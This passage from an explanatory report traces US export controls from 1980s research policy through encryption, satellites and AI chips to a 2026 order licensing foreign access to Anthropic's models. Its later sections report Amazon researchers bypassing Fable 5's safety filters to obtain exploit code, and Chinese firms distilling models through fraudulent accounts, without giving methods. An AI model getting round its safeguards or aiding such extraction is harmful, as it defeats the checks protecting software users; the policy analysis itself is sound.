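4. The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

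The fourth condition addresses the objection that the excluded will go elsewhere. For the few unclassified projects that met all four conditions, the panel would have let the government bar citizens of certain countries from taking part and review manuscripts for 60 days. Universities would still have decided what to publish. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment", in which the United States stays ahead by inventing faster, to security by secrecy. It based this preference on its judgement of how science works and did not measure how much controls slowed research.

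President Reagan settled the matter in September 1985 with directive NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), which made it policy that fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. Under the directive, an agency that thinks a federally funded project needs secrecy should classify it, ideally before awarding the money. On paper this was more open than the Corson Report, because it did not provide for restrictions short of classification, except where a statute allowed them.

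Even supporters worried about that exception. Branscomb (1985), in *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, welcomed the directive but pointed out that agencies could still use export-control laws against unclassified work. The deemed-export exemption for fundamental research later reduced this risk. The policy has lasted, and Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021) still uses the directive's definition.

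### Encryption exports in the 1990s

NSDD-189 protected research papers but not products, and American law treated encryption software as a munition. For much of the 1990s, companies could freely export only weak versions with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. At the end of 1996, the government moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list and allowed 56-bit exports for two years to firms that promised to develop "key recovery", a way for officials with legal authority to obtain a user's key. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.

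Stronger products were already available abroad. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, and at least 167 of the products used strong encryption. Some foreign firms advertised that American products involved red tape or might be weak. Wolfe argued in a paper for the Cato Institute, a free-market research group, that the controls were futile because foreign products were at least as good as American ones.

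The Department of Commerce replied that most countries able to make advanced encryption shared American security concerns, and that a few leading companies supplied much of the world market. This was a reasonable argument about ordinary users, who mostly relied on whatever encryption came with their American browser or operating system. It was a poor argument about spies and criminals, who gave the United States more reason to worry, because they could avoid the controls by installing a foreign program.

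Hoffman and colleagues' count also does not show that controls caused the foreign industry to grow. They attributed some of the growth to the spread of the internet, which would have created demand for encryption anyway. The firms that mentioned American restrictions in their advertising are better evidence, since they evidently thought the controls won them customers.

The law treated printed text differently from software. In 1997 supporters of the encryption program PGP legally exported its source code as books, which volunteers in Europe scanned to rebuild the program. Researchers also challenged the controls in court as a violation of free speech, and the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* reviews these cases. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export retail products of any strength to most countries after a one-time review. In October it let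 them ship most products immediately to the European Union and eight other countries, as its *Encryption Policy* (2000) explains. Embargoes and some reviews remained.

The weak versions did harm long after the rules had changed. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the old export-grade encryption, which modern computers could break quickly.

### Satellites after 1999

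As the United States relaxed its encryption controls, it tightened those on satellites. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed just after launch. Engineers from the American companies Loral and Hughes helped review Chinese investigations of launch failures, and American officials later concluded that their help had passed on know-how useful for missiles. Congress responded by moving all commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's controls to the State Department's stricter arms rules, known as ITAR. The change took effect in March 1999 and, according to COGR, an association of American research universities, covered even research satellites and their scientific instruments.

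Under ITAR, a manufacturer needed permission to sell a satellite to an ally or discuss technical details with a foreign customer. A foreign satellite with a controlled American part fell under the same rules, so its owner could not launch it on a Chinese rocket. The French company Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, began offering "ITAR-free" satellites without such parts, and Chinese rockets launched several from 2005. The Potomac Institute's *The Decline and Fall of the ITAR Empire* argues that the rules gave both friends and adversaries a powerful incentive to develop their own technology.

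American market share certainly fell. *The Economist* reported in 2008 that American companies' share of commercial satellite manufacturing had fallen from 83% before the change to 50%. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents manufacturers and campaigned for looser rules, put the American share of exports at 73% in 1995 and 25% in 2005.

These figures probably overstate the effect of ITAR. The association's comparison starts four years before the rules changed, so it may include losses that had other causes. Demand for communications satellites also collapsed after the technology boom of the late 1990s, while European manufacturers were merging and becoming stronger. If operators order only 20 large satellites in a year, each one accounts for five percentage points of market share. When the US Air Force and the Commerce Department surveyed space companies in 2007, the companies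 attributed an average of $588 million a year in lost foreign sales to export controls. This estimate is more direct, but it relies on the companies' own explanations for each lost sale, and they wanted the rules changed.

The new European products were less independent than they seemed. In 2013 the American company Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million to settle charges that included exporting controlled electronics without licences. Some of its parts had gone into satellites that Thales Alenia sold as ITAR-free, and Thales Alenia gave up the product line. The rules had created a demand for satellites without American parts, but replacing every part was difficult.

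In 2014 the United States moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's list but kept its ban on sales to China. A recovery in US market share might have shown how much ITAR had reduced it, but SpaceX soon began building thousands of satellites for its own internet service, which makes the figures from before and after the change hard to compare.

The rules were aimed mainly at China, and they kept its rockets out of much of the launch market because most Western satellites had American parts. China still developed its own communications and navigation satellites, though it had strong military reasons to do so regardless of the rules.

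### Chips since 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the aim as limiting exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. The rules also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, in an attempt to withhold tacit knowledge as well as equipment.

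American policy has shifted since then. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed slower versions for China, and the government then restricted those too. In January 2026 it loosened its controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusing licences for certain chips with case-by-case review. The main chip affected was Nvidia's H200, which is powerful but not the company's best. According to the Federal Register (2026), a company may ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to customers in the United States, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment. Chinese buyers must also screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

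Access, domestic output and the quality of AI models each give a different impression of how the controls have worked.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. That figure leaves out chips that Chinese companies had stockpiled, smuggled or rented abroad.

**Domestic output.** Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has gained many of Nvidia's former customers. But Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations, in an analysis that favoured keeping the controls, estimated that Huawei's output was about 5% of Nvidia's by total computing power, and would fall to 2% by 2027 because Nvidia was growing faster.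 Many of Huawei's chips, like the ITAR-free satellites, had foreign parts. The chips' main components came from a Taiwanese factory, through an intermediary, until the supply was cut off.

**AI models.** Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on only 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Critics of the controls took this as evidence that scarcity had made Chinese engineers more efficient. But Nvidia had designed the H800 for China and could legally sell it there until late 2023, so a gap in the controls also helped make V3 possible. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money.

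A seven-month gap in models is compatible with a much larger gap in chips, because developers can read published research, use their chips more efficiently and concentrate them on a few important projects. A chip shortage may matter more when a company wants to run a model for millions of customers or try many experiments at once, and a ranking of each country's best model would not show that.

### Renting chips abroad

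Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally avoid the ban by renting chips in a third country. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The chips stayed in a country such as Malaysia, and only the results went to China.

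Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in South-East Asia to Chinese companies, drew attention to this gap. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of the company, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid upsetting relations with China. If so, diplomacy weakened enforcement without a change to the rules.

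The new rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. The rule controls chips according to how the data centre will use them, and still does not treat renting as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement applies worldwide.

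Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, that is:

989 × 16 = 15,824

The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s. The H800 does calculations at the same speed, so DeepSeek's 2,048 chips scored about 32 million, nearly three times the limit. Data centres that operate together count as one. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected centres, which would be enough for many uses but awkward for training a large model.

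Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The United States cannot easily take back chips that are already in Malaysia, but it can refuse to supply more. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the United States considers the risk of diversion high, but exempts many American-owned customers. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up worldwide licensing for chips and controlled some AI models.

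The November rule could help Huawei as ITAR helped Alcatel. Chinese companies that lose access to rented American chips will have more reason to buy Chinese ones, provided Huawei can make enough. If it cannot, they will have less computing power.

### Telling delay from encouragement

One way to judge whether a ban prompted a new foreign product is to check whether the effort began before the ban. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and announced in 2015 that it wanted to make most of its own chips, so the controls of 2022 did not create that ambition. They may have made it more credible. Before the controls, Chinese AI companies had little reason to choose slower domestic chips with unfamiliar software. Afterwards they often had no choice, and their orders paid for Huawei's next design.

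In the summer of 2025 the United States let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. They evidently wanted independence even when imports were available. Critics of the controls can argue that earlier bans had taught China not to rely on American suppliers, while supporters can argue that China would have replaced those suppliers sooner or later. The episode does not settle which side is right, but it suggests that relaxing a control will not necessarily win back the market.

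Controls have most easily pushed countries and companies to build their own technology when they were already close to doing so. European companies built good satellites before 1999 and used American parts largely because it was convenient. When the United States shut Britain out of its nuclear work in 1946, Britain had scientists who had helped build the bomb. China was much further behind in making advanced chips and also lacked the most precise lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them, and the Dutch government has not allowed their sale to China.

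That is close to the Corson panel's fourth condition, and it explains much of the difference between chips and encryption. A mathematician needs no rare machine to invent a cipher, and a single copy of a program can serve everyone. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a study for Congress, found that very few technologies useful to weapons programmes were produced only in the United States. It concluded that controls could delay those programmes, but only if other suppliers cooperated. Other suppliers have mostly cooperated on chips, though some American lawmakers want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits more fully.

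The clearest sign that export controls had helped create a rival to Nvidia would be customers outside China choosing Huawei's chips when they could freely buy Nvidia's. Buyers in China choose Huawei's chips partly because the US and Chinese governments have limited the alternatives. Until Huawei makes such sales abroad, rising Chinese output is better evidence that China is replacing foreign chips than that it is catching up.

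## What happened when access to AI models was licensed?

Chip controls limit how much computing power a country can buy. In June 2026 the US government also tried to control who could use finished AI models. For 18 days it required a licence for any foreign national to use the two newest models of the American company Anthropic, which responded by shutting them off for everyone. The order had a doubtful legal basis, and competing models could already do most of what had prompted it. Letting vetted defenders use a powerful model first is easier to justify, but it gains only months, and most defenders still have to wait.

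### Methods, weights and access

An AI developer can restrict three things. Research methods are the ideas, code and training recipes behind a model. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's help. Access means sending questions over the internet to a model that stays on the developer's computers.

| What the developer shares | What the recipient can do | Can the developer take it back? |
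|---|---|---|
| Research methods | Build a similar model, given enough data and computing power | No |
| Weights | Run the model, alter it and pass it on | No |
| Access | Ask questions and keep the answers | Yes, except for answers already given |

Strictly speaking, only methods and weights are know-how. A customer with access to a model gets only what that know-how produces, much as Saudi Arabia would get fuel from a "black box" enrichment plant without seeing the centrifuges.

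Distillation lets a company gain some of the abilities of someone else's model without seeing its weights. The company sends that model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, which costs less than developing those abilities alone. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked like those of ordinary busy customers.

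A distilled copy is not as good as stolen weights. The copier still needs skilled engineers, a decent model to start from and a lot of computing power, and the copy learns mainly about the subjects covered by the copier's questions. Developers can also make distillation harder. The filters on Anthropic's Fable 5 model screen for attempts to extract its abilities as well as for dangerous questions about hacking, biology and chemistry, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

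### From a limited release to a worldwide shutdown

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Instead it gave access to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could start repairing important software first. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that this "sounds necessary to me" (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, 2026).

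On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* cites a *Financial Times* report that these countries included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India and Japan. The same day, the White House issued an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation with AI companies on the release of advanced models.

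A week later Anthropic released a stronger model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, passed questions about hacking and biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

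At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide, including for all its American customers.

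Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and that probably no developer could make a model impossible to trick. It wrote that applying this standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers.

The safeguards are separate, smaller AI systems that read each exchange and block anything that looks dangerous. Anthropic sets them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. A bypass is minor if it gets an answer that only the margin would have blocked, more serious if it unlocks a specific harmful task, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classifies the Amazon technique as minor. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model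 it tried could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also reports that government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Officials may have worried more about what a hostile government might do with the technique than about what the technique had already produced. *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the South China Morning Post, linked the administration's approach to fears of misuse by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

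On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the order by exempting a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) first reported that the list covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that Fable 5 remained blocked. For a few days, approved organisations could therefore use Mythos 5, but nobody could use Fable 5, the safer version.

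OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models the same day, but only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Two White House offices had asked for this limit. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default.

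The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts more harmless programming work.

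### Is access an export?

The Commerce Department had never before treated the use of an AI model as an export. Its letter cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an item that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. The department often sends such letters about chip sales to particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

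Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the main objection, which is that letting foreign nationals use Fable 5 does not export it. Under the deemed-export rule, a company in the United States exports a technology to a foreign national only if it "releases" the technology or its source code to that person. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. People who use Fable 5 see its answers but never its weights or code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the order also broke with the department's earlier advice that remote use is not an export.

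The department's best reply is probably that if a rival can reproduce a model's abilities from enough of its answers, a process called distillation, then the answers transfer the technology piece by piece. Harvard Law Review doubts this argument because the rules exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though an engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. If that possibility does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a model's answer one. The comparison is imperfect because distillation is easier to automate, but that seems a better reason to change the law than to interpret it more broadly.

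Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that an AI model's individual answers could count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. That might cover detailed instructions for building a restricted machine. His argument would not easily justify an order covering every question, including requests to correct grammar.

Congress has considered giving the department clearer authority. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the department regulate remote use of controlled items, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department does not have this power yet. The department's November 2026 rule on rented chips fits that reading, because it controls shipments of chips but does not treat renting them as an export.

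No court has ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once the models were available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government could therefore send a similar letter to another company.

Export rules also favour the kind of release that is hardest to reverse. They exempt software that is already widely available to the public, and Reddie notes that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have so far avoided restriction. A developer loses control of a model once its weights are public, so export controls can work only at certain chokepoints, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Scientists have a similar incentive to publish a worrying result when sharing it privately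 requires a licence but publishing it does not.

### Who gets access in December 2026

Anthropic now offers its most capable model in two forms. The public can use Fable 5.2, which has filters for hacking and biology. Mythos 5.2 is the same model with fewer limits, available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted through a programme for security work or one for the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

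Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the security programme's three levels. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access. Organisations can also apply for Red Team Access or the highest level, Specialized Access. The US government helps review every new applicant for the highest level.

Applicants must prove who they are, describe their work and meet security requirements. Defense Access users, for example, must adopt a login method that resists phishing by 15 December 2026. A stolen login would give a thief the same access as the approved user. Anthropic is also cautious about organisations that mainly serve armed forces, intelligence agencies or police, and about places where someone could force an organisation to hand over its access.

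These conditions are easier to enforce than most conditions on know-how because Anthropic normally keeps records of how customers use its models and can narrow or withdraw their access at any time. The June shutdown showed how fast a developer can withdraw access, but also how many innocent users can lose a service at once.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the Trump administration's framework for advanced models a de facto licensing system. As of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

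### Time to patch, and for whom

Limited access is meant to give defenders time. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June. If the company had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws that day.

Anthropic says, however, that the slow part is now checking, reporting and patching the flaws its models find. The number of flaws found therefore overstates how much safer the software has become.

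Most defenders did not get this head start. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools. The roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing in June were at most 0.1% of these. They protect a much larger share of people, because many of them maintain software that others rely on. Anthropic estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But repairs to the partners' software do not fix code that belongs to a hospital or a small software company. Security leaders asked the government to lift the June controls because the controls put defenders at a disadvantage, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

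Allies fared worse than American companies. The exemption of 26 June restored Mythos 5 only to organisations in the United States, and four days later Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its foreign partners. The allies' loss was less serious than Britain's in 1946, when Congress ended Britain's share in nuclear research, because they lost the use of a product rather than a part in making it. But they have now seen the US government cut off an important security tool without warning, which gives them a reason to want their own models.

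Limited access gives a few AI developers a lot of influence. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that OpenAI also vets researchers before giving them a less restricted model. A security firm the developers turn down may be unable to compete with one they approve. The developers make money from the customers they choose, so their decisions may not match the public interest.

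Leaving the choice to officials would create a different problem, because they could be suspected of singling out a company. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, and Just Security notes speculation that the government had targeted the company. The request to OpenAI two weeks later makes this less likely, but the government could have answered the suspicion better by publishing its reasons.

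One way to include more defenders is to share a model's results instead of access to it. Since August 2026, business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their own code and suggest repairs, without instructing the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that a patch or an alert carries much less risk than direct use. A list of flaws could still help someone who scanned another company's code, but they would have to work out the attack without Mythos 5.

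### How long the delay lasts

A limited release helps only until comparable models are available elsewhere. In early June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. Only weeks later, on 26 June, 80 days after the April announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws. In Ding's model, an announcement like the one in April can make a rival speed up, but OpenAI may already have been far along by then.

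OpenAI's model also had safeguards. Open-weight models are more worrying because their makers can neither monitor users nor withdraw access, and users can remove the safeguards. In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. Its later estimate for Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, was seven months. If either figure held for hacking, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would have appeared between July and November 2026. But these general averages may not apply to hacking, and the lag looks shorter than it is when a developer keeps its best model private for months.

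A developer that publishes a model's weights, as Moonshot does with its Kimi models, cannot license each user. It could instead limit the danger by removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training data, much as the Arc Institute left dangerous viruses out of Evo 2's.

Unlike licensing, removing training data does not depend on knowing who the user is, so it still has some effect after people have downloaded the model. But hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which developers have good reason to keep, so a filtered model might still be good at it. As with Evo 2, someone with the weights could also train the model on the missing material. Removing the data also makes the model less useful to defenders, whereas a licence can give them the full version.

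The delay from a limited release is therefore probably between three months and a year. That is long enough to patch a web browser that updates itself, but much too short to patch power grids and water systems.

### A closed national project

Restricting the use of a model does not stop rivals from discovering how to build one. Some American writers therefore want to keep the research methods secret too, inside a national project modelled on the one that built the atomic bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this in 2024, and a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme that November. Supporters think the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task, would gain a decisive military advantage. They want democracies to build it first, which would be harder if rivals could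 copy their methods.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumption about military advantage for the sake of argument and reach the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, China and Russia would have reason to stop an American project before it succeeded. They might use cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, hoping the United States would not risk nuclear war in response.

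In their analysis, a country can race without a serious risk of war in only three situations:

- Its rivals do not understand what is at stake. This contradicts the case for racing, which assumes that they do.
- Its rivals believe they can still win. In that case the race is close, and the country might lose it.
- It keeps the project secret. Katzke and Futerman think this is probably impossible because the project would be so large.

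They add that a race would leave less time to learn how to control the system. A system that could overpower foreign armies would also give the people in charge of it enormous power at home, and secrecy would keep the public from having any say.

The claim that secrecy is out of reach is about hiding the project itself. A government could announce a project and still protect its methods, as the United States did with the bomb after 1945. This might slow a rival somewhat, but it would not help prevent an attack. A rival that knew about the project but could not see its progress might even overestimate how far along it was.

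Methods would also be harder to protect than in 1940, when only a few laboratories could do the crucial experiments on fission. In 2026 two competing companies reached similar results on a hacking test within three months, and thousands of people, many of them foreign nationals, already know much of how such models work. The June order initially shut Anthropic's foreign employees out of the company's own models. A closed project would have to either give such people security clearances or do without them.

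It is less certain that a rival would attack. The United States considered striking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not, and nobody attacked the American laboratories while the United States alone had the bomb. Leaders may doubt that superintelligence is close, or fear retaliation more than falling behind. A rival that does not believe superintelligence would be decisive is less likely to attack, but it also gives the United States less reason to race.

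Katzke and Futerman instead propose an agreement not to build superintelligence, with checks that both sides comply. They believe that each country would prefer mutual restraint to a race and would race only if it expected the other to. They also expect that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That looks doubtful in 2026, because the leading companies sell their most advanced models to ordinary businesses and use the same data centres to develop the next ones. Unless inspectors can make this distinction, rejecting a closed national project would not end the race, because the companies would continue without one.
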